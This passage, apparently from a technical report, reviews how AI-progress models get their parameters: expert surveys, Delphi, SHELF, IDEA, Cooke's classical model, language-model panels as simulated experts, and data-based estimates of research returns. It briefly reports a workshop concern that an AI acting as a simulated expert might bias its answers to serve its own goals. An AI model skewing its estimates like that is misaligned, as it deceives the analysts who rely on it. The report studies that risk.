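In both groups, though, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was very similar in strength. METR's pilot with experts and superforecasters also hinted that people disagree less about what would follow from an AI capability than about how soon AI will reach it. If this holds generally, the choice of whom to ask matters less when modellers want estimates of effects than when they want dates. But a correlation across people doesn't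 show what each of them thinks a change in AI would cause, and findings about unemployment may not apply to research output.

Researchers seem to underestimate how much they disagree. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much their view of when machines would do every task differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much". Sarma and colleagues put a different question to the LEAP panel. A quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

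Discussion doesn't necessarily remove such differences. Hadshar quotes written summaries from the tournament's teams that show where participants still disagreed. Some estimated spending by applying a modest multiplier to the cost of current projects, while others followed Cotra in expecting rapid growth until it reached the limits of company budgets. On algorithms, some extended the past trend, while others thought that rate couldn't last.

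By the end, the participants knew what they disagreed about, which a survey of isolated individuals cannot show. The modeller can therefore keep "the trend continues" and "the trend stops" as separate scenarios, each with its own probability, because a single average growth rate would describe a world that neither side expected. The modeller can also weight the participants by their past accuracy, if they have answered enough questions whose outcomes are known.

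## Structured elicitation of expert judgement

In structured elicitation, an analyst follows a fixed protocol for choosing experts, wording questions, giving feedback and combining answers. Weighting people by their past accuracy is one part of this. Engineers and scientists use such protocols for quantities they can't measure directly, such as the chance of a rare accident at a nuclear plant. A protocol can fix some problems with AI surveys. Experts who misread a question can find out and correct their answers, and an analyst who has committed to an averaging method can't choose one after seeing the experts' dates. These fixes don't guarantee accurate answers, and the evidence on accuracy is better for some parts of the protocols than for others.

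### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Experts read the same briefing, and each gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and reasons, the experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates converge. Anonymity makes it harder for the group to defer to its most senior member. Three rounds typically take three to four months, and a study of five American nuclear plants needed several hundred experts and several years.

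Convergence in experts' answers is weak evidence that they have learned anything. If every expert moves halfway towards the median, the spread halves but the median stays the same. The experts' written reasons are more useful, because they show whether people changed their answers in response to an argument or just to the group's numbers.

In 1999, Rowe and Wright reviewed tests of the Delphi method. Delphi groups did better than a plain average of individual answers in 12 studies, worse in two and tied in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

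In the Sheffield framework (SHELF), experts meet in person or by video with a facilitator. Each expert first privately writes down a plausible range, a median and quartiles. The experts then compare and discuss their answers, and the group agrees on a single probability distribution. This distribution should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so experts can accept it without giving up their own views. The facilitator fits a curve and reads out some of its implications, such as the probability that the value exceeds 0.5, so the group can object. SHELF works well when experts know different parts of a subject, but less well when they disagree deeply, because a single curve can hide that half the group expects an early date and the other half a late one.

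Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) as a modified Delphi. Experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers as a group, then revise them in private, and the analyst combines the revised answers. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their percentage confidence that the true value lies between those two. Letting experts choose this percentage reduces overconfidence, since many people give much too narrow a range when asked for a 90% one.

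The analyst then rescales the ranges to a common confidence level, such as 80%. Suppose an expert's best guess for the elasticity of research labour is 0.2, and the expert is 60% confident that it lies between 0.1 and 0.4. A simple rule multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 80/60, which gives an 80% range of about 0.07 to 0.47.

Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA by having 76 participants in eight groups remotely answer 14 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. A group's pooled answers were almost always better than its individual members' answers, and discussion improved both, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. The questions were about the near future in a well-monitored place, so they resemble forecasts of benchmark scores more than estimates of an exponent.

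### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke's classical model, developed in the late 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit et al., 2019) traces the method to the "opinion pool", a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Earlier users of the pool could choose any weights, and Cooke supplied a rule for calculating them.

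For each question, an expert gives three values: one that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true answers fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formulas for scoring departures from this pattern:

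T = 2N × Σ s_k × ln(s_k / p_k)

C = the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T

N is the number of seed questions, s_k is the share of true answers that fell in bin k, and p_k is the share expected from a perfectly calibrated expert. T is zero when s_k and p_k match in every bin and grows as they diverge. C, the calibration score, is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

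Suppose the true answers to ten seed questions fall in expert A's four bins 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, and in expert B's 4, 1, 1 and 4 times. A's pattern is about as close to the ideal as ten questions allow. B is badly overconfident, because eight of the ten answers fall outside the ranges that B considered 90% likely to contain them.

An expert could get good calibration from very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score:

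I = the average over all seed questions of Σ p_k × ln(p_k / r_k)

Here r_k is the share of the total range that bin k covers. The total range for a question is the smallest interval containing every expert's quantiles and the true answer, extended by 10% at each end. If the total range runs from 0 to 120 and A's quantiles are 30, 60 and 90, each bin covers a quarter of the range, and A scores 0.37. If B's quantiles are 54, 60 and 66, the two middle bins cover 5% each, and B scores 1.76. The table assumes both experts give similar ranges on all ten questions.

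| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 4, 1, 1, 4 |
| T | 0.89 | 27.3 |
| Calibration score, C | 0.83 | 0.000005 |
| Information score, I | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| C × I | 0.30 | 0.000009 |

An expert's weight is proportional to C × I if C reaches a cut-off, and is zero otherwise. The analyst scores the pooled forecast on the seed questions as if it came from another expert, and chooses the cut-off that gives it the highest C × I. Any cut-off above 0.000005 excludes B. Without a cut-off, B would still get only 0.003% of the weight, despite being almost five times as informative. Calibration scores can differ by factors of many thousands, which is rare for information scores, so the weights depend mostly on calibration.

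### Evidence on performance weighting

The best-known result in the method's favour comes from 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens analysed. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 44 of them, and better than both equal weights and the single best expert in 27. But the measure of success was C × I, the same product that sets the weights, which may have favoured Cooke's method automatically. If the analyst also uses the same seed questions for weighting and grading, a lucky expert gets both a high weight and a high grade.

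A fairer test uses some of the seed questions to set the weights and the others to score the pooled forecast. Eggstaff and colleagues did this for nearly all the studies then available and found that Cooke's weights still did significantly better than equal weights. In 2017 Colson and Cooke used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights in 33 more recent studies. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of them, compared with 32 when the same questions were used for both setting the weights and scoring the forecast.

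The advantage of Cooke's weights on the held-back questions comes entirely from narrower ranges. The pooled forecast with Cooke's weights was about twice as informative as the one with equal weights, but its calibration score was about 75% as high, so the product of the two scores was about 1.5 times as high. Cooke's weights therefore suit someone who needs a precise estimate, but equal weights may be the better choice for a modeller whose main worry is that the range for an exponent is already too narrow.

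Robert Clemen and other critics object that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which experts do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. With 20 seed questions, for example, an expert could earn a perfect score of 1 without any knowledge of the subject. The expert would set one range far too high, one far too low, and the other 18 so wide that they're certain to contain the truth, with the median absurdly low in nine of those and absurdly high in the other nine. The true answers would then fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 times in the four bins, which gives the perfect score. An honest, perfectly calibrated expert would score only about 0.5 on average. An analyst would notice anything this crude, but might not notice an expert who widened a few ranges after doing badly on practice questions.

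Luck also affects the weights substantially. A perfectly calibrated expert's score is roughly equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many seed questions there are. If two such experts are equally informative and their scores are independent, there is a one-in-three chance that one gets at least three times the other's weight.

Bolger and Rowe doubt that ten seed questions are enough to tell whether someone is calibrated. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports their calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. If one expert's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time and another's only 80% of the time, the second expert will do at least as well as the first on 38% of ten-question tests. A short set of seed questions can identify people who are badly overconfident,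 as ten questions did with expert B, but it can't reliably rank the rest.

Seed questions that share a cause give the analyst even less information. If all ten concern benchmark scores in a year of unusually fast progress, most of the answers may fall in a well-calibrated expert's upper bins. Calleo found in simulations that a test using the standard score can reject up to 68% of calibrated experts when it is meant to reject 5%. In three real studies, on political violence, terrorism, and oil markets and growth, 18 to 21 seed questions provided about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can provide more information than about 15 independent ones.

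A simple correction is to divide T by the factor by which dependence reduces the effective number of questions. If ten questions are worth only five, the factor is 2, and expert B's calibration score rises from 0.000005 to 0.003. A's score is then about 270 times B's, down from about 160,000 times. A still gets nearly all the weight, but the weights can change noticeably in less extreme cases. Calleo found that factors between 1.25 and 2 moved more than 5% of the total weight in 29–44% of 45 published studies.

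### Eliciting the structure of a model

These protocols provide numbers for variables that someone has already chosen. Experts can also help choose the variables and the links between them, often by building a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. Murray and colleagues start from the final outcome and split it into the steps it requires, stopping when an expert can estimate each step. Smaller steps are easier to estimate, but listing them can leave out routes to the outcome that an expert would have allowed for when judging the whole.

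The number of judgements needed grows quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities. Modellers can reduce this number by assuming a simple rule for how the causes combine. For example, if an attacker can get into a network by either of two routes, with chances of 30% and 40%, the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 58%. This rule needs only two probabilities, but it assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that most current risk models assume independence with little justification. Replacing the assumption takes more judgement, because five parameters have ten pairwise correlations to estimate and ten parameters have 45.

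The arrows in a standard Bayesian network also can't form a loop like the one in the minimal model, a limitation that matters more for AI progress than for most risks. A modeller can get around this by giving each variable a separate copy for each year, so that capability in 2027 affects labour in 2027 and efficiency in 2028. Experts then have to say whether each link keeps the same strength from year to year, which is difficult but also one of the main things people disagree about.

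An analyst can check whether experts agree on a causal structure by having each draw the arrows separately. Eight variables in a fixed causal order allow 28 possible arrows. If two experts each draw eight arrows and have five in common, they agree about 22 of the 28 pairs of variables, or 79%, but two people who each placed eight arrows at random would agree about 59% on average. The experts share fewer than half of the 11 arrows that at least one of them drew.

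Validation is harder, because two experts can agree and both be wrong. To test their review process, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to check, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three, so he wasn't just approving whatever he saw. But a test with one person and three planted errors can't measure how often subtler mistakes get through.

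The same test would work for a model's structure. An analyst could remove diminishing returns from one copy of the equations and experiment compute from another, then see which reviewers notice. Many people read *AI 2027* without reporting that its model in effect set β to zero. Testing its reviewers with planted errors beforehand would have shown whether they were likely to catch such a mistake.

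Conditional trees are a more focused way to elicit structure. The interviewer starts with a distant outcome and asks which earlier events would most change the expert's forecast of it, then repeats the question for each of those events. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported using this method with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions bearing on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts. The tree questions that would resolve by 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

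An informative question needn't correspond to a strong causal link, though. A question's informativeness can be measured by the expected improvement in a forecaster's Brier score from learning the answer. For example, an outcome might have a 20% probability, which would rise to 35% if a milestone happened and fall to 5% if it didn't. If the milestone has a 50% chance of happening, the expected improvement is 0.0225. If the milestone is instead 97% likely and its absence would cut the outcome's probability to 3.8%, the expected improvement is only 0.0008, although the link is about as strong. Conditional trees therefore favour events that are still uncertain, and can leave out strong links that everyone takes for granted. As with the conditional forecasts that METR collected, an event in a conditional tree can also change a forecast without causing the outcome.

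### Uses in AI risk

Most applications of structured elicitation to AI concern the harm AI might do. The closest in method to a model of AI progress is the cyber-risk work of Murray and colleagues, because it also turns benchmark results into effects outside the benchmark. Experts consider a hypothetical AI system that can reliably solve a given benchmark task (more than nine times out of ten) but no harder one. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group using that system is to develop a particular kind of malware. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve from capability to risk. A similar procedure could produce the curve from capability to uplift, u(S), in the minimal model.

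A model with 20 such parameters, five levels of capability and four numbers per answer requires each expert to give 400 numbers per round. Murray and colleagues say that one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, even when parameters that AI could hardly change are left out. They combine the answers by drawing all the parameters for each simulation from one randomly chosen expert.

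*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method with nine cybersecurity experts, who gave two rounds of estimates for one of nine risk models. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. Both patterns would be a problem for models of AI progress, whose key parameters are mostly unbounded and concern systems more capable than any that exist.

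A second panel can show how much the estimates depend on who takes part. In an earlier study, published in March 2025, two human panels each estimated the probability of successful malware development at the same five levels of capability. Their averages differed by 16.6 percentage points, although both rose with the difficulty of the tasks. The protocol therefore produced a consistent ordering but not the reliable probabilities that a model needs.

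*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest study in this field, used the Delphi method to collect ratings of 24 AI risks from 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe by late 2030, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They estimated that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of doing so if organisations and governments carried on as before. The average estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%).

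Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies, and say that small changes to the definition of a catastrophe could move some risks across the 10% threshold. An expert could also have had in mind either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is a much lower bar. As in AI Impacts' surveys, the confidence interval is a poor guide to how far individual experts disagree.

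The 24 answers also leave the total risk unclear. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. If they overlapped completely, it could be as low as the chance of the most likely one. The definitions do overlap, since an AI that helps design a bioweapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. Asking the experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe would have shown how much they thought the risks overlapped. The same check would be useful for AI progress, where experts might give separate speed-ups for coding, experiment design and research taste without considering how they combine.

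Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop had more general doubts. They said that few people know both AI and the relevant field well, and that it's unclear whether superforecasters can fill the gap on highly technical questions. Their report describes elicitation as partly a substitute for better evaluations, and warns that relying on it too much moves the uncertainty into subjective judgement. Some participants also doubted that a more detailed model is worth building when the data are poor, because its results can look more accurate than they are.

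The report suggests checks that don't require a catastrophe to occur. A modeller can vary each guessed parameter to see which matter, or compare one component of the model with a controlled trial. Several groups could also build separate models and see where the results differ. Trials are easier to arrange for AI progress than for catastrophes, as METR's trials of coding tools show.

### Language models as simulated experts

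Human panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing them with language models. They give each simulated expert a professional profile, such as malware analyst or threat-intelligence specialist, and the same evidence a human would see. In *Scalable Delphi*, another language model acts as facilitator and summarises the arguments between rounds.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They showed each panel all but one of the success rates of various AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and had it estimate the missing one. Across three benchmarks, the estimates from panels based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98. These estimates were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, whereas guessing the mean of the other results was off by 12 to 20.

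When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations fell to between −0.40 and 0.30, so the panels had relied on the models' knowledge of particular AI systems. Such knowledge is a legitimate kind of expertise, but it mostly helps to place a system among others that already exist. Forecasts of AI progress always concern systems that outperform existing ones, and on one benchmark the errors were largest when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent shown to the panel.

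The simulated experts were worse at expressing uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as confidence intervals. The five-expert panels are also much less diverse than their size suggests. On a set of ransomware questions, different profiles using the same language model gave first answers that differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and feedback reduced this to 0.5. When the same profile was used with two different language models, the answers differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 after feedback. If the errors of five profiles have a correlation of 0.9, the panel provides about as much information as 1.1 independent experts. An analyst would learn more from five different language models, though these were also trained on much of the same text.

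Comparisons between simulated and human panels gave mixed results. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's panel was within 5 points of one human panel on average, closer than the two human panels were to each other. In Murray and colleagues' cyber-risk study, simulated experts matched humans well on probabilities, but often expected less uplift on quantities and were more certain of their answers. Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat an elicitation about melting ice sheets. For sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming, the simulated panels gave a median of about 65 mm, compared with a human median of 120 mm. For 2300, the two language models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

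One disagreement in the ransomware study came from the wording of a question. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most simulated experts multiplied the two to get $165,000, but the question was about the amount paid by victims who do pay. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified it, GPT-5.1's panel came within 6% of the human median. The simulated panels were useful here despite being inaccurate, because they exposed the ambiguity. Researchers could likewise use simulated panels to test the questions in a survey of research managers before taking up the time of scarce human experts.

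Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tested a simulated panel on 100 yes-or-no Metaculus questions with known outcomes. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus community and had a better calibration score. But calibration is only part of accuracy, and the outcomes of past events may be in a language model's training data.

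Jackson and colleagues raise a problem of circularity, since the estimates come from the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A more capable AI might bias its answers to serve its own goals. The problem also takes a simpler form for AI progress. A language model that estimates the elasticity of research labour was probably trained on the AI Futures Project's posts and the debate about compute bottlenecks, so an answer that matches the published guesses is not evidence that they are right.

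### Seed questions for a model of AI progress

No published study seems to have used a full protocol of this kind to set the parameters of a model of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 13 Delphi studies between 2014 and 2024 on the future of AI, covering health care, manufacturing and general capabilities. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports the Delphi study closest in subject to modelling AI progress, which was run to set a research agenda. Fifteen experts proposed questions and methods for forecasting AI, and 12 of them rated the proposals for importance and feasibility. Checking the accuracy of forecasts was among the highest priorities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) still lists scalable, calibrated expert judgement among the needs of AI risk modelling.

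Cooke's model would need seed questions that draw on the same knowledge as the parameters. Resolved questions about benchmarks, revenue and compute are easy to find, but they mainly test whether people can extend a trend. The following would come closer to testing knowledge of causes:

| Quantity in the model | Possible seed question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of research labour, a | How many more experiments did a team finish in the six months after it doubled in size? | Growing teams often get more compute too |
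| Elasticity of experiment compute, b | How much did a team's output fall when it lost half its chips for a month? | A short shortage may do less harm than a long one |
| Value of small experiments | What share of improvements found at small scale still worked at a hundred times the compute? | Teams rarely scale up their worst ideas |
| Uplift, u | How much time will AI save in a randomised trial that is about to report? | Trials are few and go out of date quickly |
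| Research taste | How much better did the proposals that senior researchers ranked highest perform than a random selection? | Companies seldom run the rejected proposals |
| Points of capability per tenfold rise in compute, k | How far apart are the scores of two unreleased models from the same family? | Only the developer has the results |

AI companies hold most of these answers, and employees may already know their own company's. An independent evaluator with access to several companies could collect the answers and ask each question only of people outside the company it came from. Twenty questions from different companies, years and types of research would also be less dependent on one another than twenty benchmark scores from a single year.

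Skill on seed questions may not carry over to a parameter that nobody can observe. METR's first trial gives some reason for concern, because the developers who took part would have looked like reliable judges of uplift if tested on seed questions about task length, yet they got the direction of AI's effect wrong.

How much this matters depends on how extreme the weights are. Suppose that A's typical error on the seed questions is half of B's. If this skill carries over, A's typical error on the parameter is 1 and B's is 2. If it doesn't, both have a typical error of about 1.58, which leaves a plain average just as accurate as before. With independent errors and no shared bias, the combined estimate has these typical errors:

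| Weights for A and B | Skill carries over | Skill doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 65% and 35% | 0.96 | 1.17 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.89 | 1.30 |
| 100% and 0% | 1.00 | 1.58 |

The 80–20 split has a lower average squared error than equal weights if the chance that skill carries over is above 50%. Giving A all the weight, as Cooke's model nearly does in the earlier example, beats equal weights only if that chance is above 83%. If the chance is exactly 50%, the best split is 65–35, which does much better than equal weights if the skill carries over and only slightly worse if it doesn't. Someone who is unsure about the objection should therefore move the weights only part of the way from equal.

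Analysts could test the objection by weighting experts according to their scores on seed questions about trends, then checking whether those weights improve the answers to seed questions about causes, such as the results of trials. The test would need many experts. If luck accounts for half of the variation in each set of scores, a true correlation of 0.7 between the two skills would appear as 0.35, just below the level needed for statistical significance with 30 experts. With 100 experts, a true correlation of about 0.4 would reach significance.

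Even a good result on seed questions would cover only changes that companies have made. An expert who correctly predicts what happens when a team doubles in size has shown some understanding of the elasticity of labour over that range, but the models apply the same elasticity to thousandfold increases, where it may not hold. For parameters extrapolated this far, the most defensible use of seed questions is to remove the few wildly overconfident experts and weight the rest almost equally.

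## Estimating the same quantities from data, and combining the two

Researchers can estimate the quantities in a causal model statistically instead of asking experts. They have done this for several quantities in AI progress, using records of wages, computing power, publications and benchmark scores. These records are short, and every estimate so far depends on assumptions chosen by judgement.

### A comparison from energy technology

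Meng, Way, Verdolini and Anadon (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with those of simple statistical models, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The models extrapolated how fast costs had fallen in the past, either over time or as cumulative production grew. Overall, the models did better than the experts, but both underestimated progress for almost every technology. In forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

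This result should also apply to the parts of AI progress that resemble a cost series, such as the price of computation. For those parts, a modeller can start from the trend and ask experts to justify any departure from it. The 2022 forecasting tournament supports this approach, since a trend rule did at least as well as the individual participants.

It carries over much less well to the exponents in a causal model. Solar panel prices can be observed every year, but nobody has ever observed an elasticity of research labour. Even in energy, a model can forecast costs well without identifying why they fall. Suppose a technology's cost falls 20% with every doubling of cumulative production, and production doubles every two years. A model based on production and a model based on time both show costs falling about 11% a year. If production then doubles only every four years, the production model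 predicts a fall of about 5% a year, while the time model still predicts 11%.

Meng and colleagues think structural change in the energy sector, driven by policy, social and market forces, probably caused the underestimate that experts and models shared. The automation of AI research would also be a structural change, so the models' better record in energy is only weak evidence that trend lines will be more accurate than experts while that change is under way.

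### Returns to research effort

If AI systems did all the research and efficiency gains let a company run proportionally more of them, φ in the minimal model would be 1. Progress would then accelerate if a, the elasticity of research labour, exceeded β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Researchers call the ratio a/β the return to research effort.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports Ho and Whitfill's estimates of this ratio for three subfields of AI. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes values below 1. Averaging the central estimates gives a = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

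The value of 1.40 for a looks suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, although larger groups usually duplicate some of each other's work. One likely reason is that Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the authors who published in each subfield, while those authors were also getting more compute every year. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of confounding would make the estimated return too high. If only a third of the 1.40 is due to labour, each doubling of efficiency takes 46% longer than the last, so there is a slowdown instead of an explosion. Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the true return could be higher. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and a few brilliant AI researchers might achieve things that any number of mediocre ones could not.

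A second method is the one Ho and Whitfill apply to OpenAI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, with spending shares as weights. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return to all research inputs together is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the weighted growth rate of the inputs. With their continuous growth rates of 1.1 for efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff, that return is

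1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

and the return to labour alone is about a third of that, or 0.32.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if a company fails to minimise its costs, its budget still reflects its beliefs about what each input adds. A spending share is therefore a kind of elicited judgement. The managers who make it have a better incentive to be accurate than survey respondents do, because they lose money if they are wrong, but they could still be wrong about how research would go with a thousand times the labour.

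### Substitution between compute and labour

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimate how easily labour can replace compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They have 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They look at how companies respond to prices. When wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee. Their main estimate, an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, means it will buy six times as many per employee. An elasticity of zero means that the ratio stays the same.

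Whitfill and Wu's alternative version, based on near-frontier experiments, estimates the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result depends heavily on an assumption about research compute. They had no yearly figures for it, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of possible frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the close fit (an R² of 0.98) is largely automatic. The elasticity estimate therefore rests only on how staff numbers moved with relative wages.

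Cunningham and colleagues cite a different figure for the same company and year, an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That makes the ratio of experiments to training nine to one instead of one to three. An error of this size would not affect the estimated elasticity if the true ratio had stayed constant over the decade, but nobody has shown that it did.

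The main estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across all their checks, but in their theory the conditions for a software-driven explosion change at 1. Above 1, an explosion is possible if the returns to research are high enough, while below 1 it also requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances, which they consider fairly implausible.

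Small differences between elasticities just below 1 have large practical consequences. The Forethought formula that limits the speed-up to about 30-fold has an elasticity of about 0.83. If labour and compute have equal weight in that formula, the estimated elasticity of 0.89 raises the limit to about 330-fold. The limit is 14-fold at one standard error below the estimate (0.79), and there is practically no limit at one standard error above it. Even taken at face value, the estimate hardly narrows the range that experts had already guessed.

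### The strength of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues combine several such estimates to test whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. Their condition is

r × e × k > 1

where r is the return to all research inputs, e is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and k, as in the minimal model, is the number of points per unit of log effective compute, about 6.5. They set r to 1, because efficiency and research inputs both seem to triple each year. The condition then requires e to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

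To estimate the actual value, they note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the time of the earlier model. For the later one, they use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 for a different model, Mythos Preview. Since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, each point increased the uplift by about 9%. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calculation "very loose" and a first draft.

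The comparison of 9% with 15% is uncertain because the 9% comes from a staff survey that the authors themselves think very likely overstates the uplift. The value of r is also uncertain. The estimates of yearly efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, partly because some cover only a model's initial training and others cover the whole development process. The table assumes that research inputs triple each year and shows how the strength of the loop changes. The last column also assumes that labour accounts for a third of research effort, roughly salaries' share of the cost of training models, so a fourfold uplift for staff raises total effort only 1.6-fold.

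| Yearly growth of efficiency | Return, r | Loop strength if all research effort rose fourfold | Loop strength if only labour did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 2.5x | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 3x | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 3.5x | 1.14 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 10x | 2.10 | 1.18 | 0.39 |

Only one combination passes the threshold of 1, and it treats a probably exaggerated uplift for engineers as if it applied to chips as well. The conclusion that the loop was too weak on average over those 16 points is therefore fairly robust, but it is less informative about the latest models. If uplift had doubled from 2x to 4x over the last four points, each point would have raised it by 19%, which is above the threshold if the uplift applied to all research effort.

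The calculation also assumes that better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable, but a company with a fixed amount of compute might gain little from innovations that help mainly at large scale. Epoch AI argues that earlier analyses underestimated software progress, which made an explosion look less likely, but also ignored innovations that depend on scale, which made it look more likely.

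### Dynamics without data

If estimates from data need this much judgement, a modeller might as well add judgement openly, but how far to take this has been disputed. In 2025, the physicist and blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, and Eli Lifland replied. Besides particular errors, they disagreed about whether a model should include dynamics for which there are hardly any data, and whether its authors should adjust fitted values by judgement.

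The main example of such a dynamic was faster-than-exponential growth in the time horizon. In many of the *AI 2027* model's simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The argument against including this is that the forecast can then depend more on the assumed speed-up than on the measurements. If the first doubling takes 5 months, 15 doublings take 40 months and 25 doublings take 46 months. Someone who overestimated today's time horizon a thousandfold would count about ten doublings too few. If they counted 15 when 25 were needed, their date would be less than seven months too early. With steady doublings, the same mistake would make it 50 months too early. A reader who sees METR's data in the model may think that the data support the date, when it depends mostly on the assumed 10%.

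The case for including a dynamic that can't yet be estimated from data is that leaving it out assumes its effect is zero, and a rough guess is better than that when the effect is important. For example, if the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling at a steady rate, there will always be longer tasks that people can do and AI can't, which Lifland and his colleagues don't believe. The historical data also come from years when AI contributed little to AI research, so a modeller who waits for data on the effect of automation will get them too late for the forecast to be useful.

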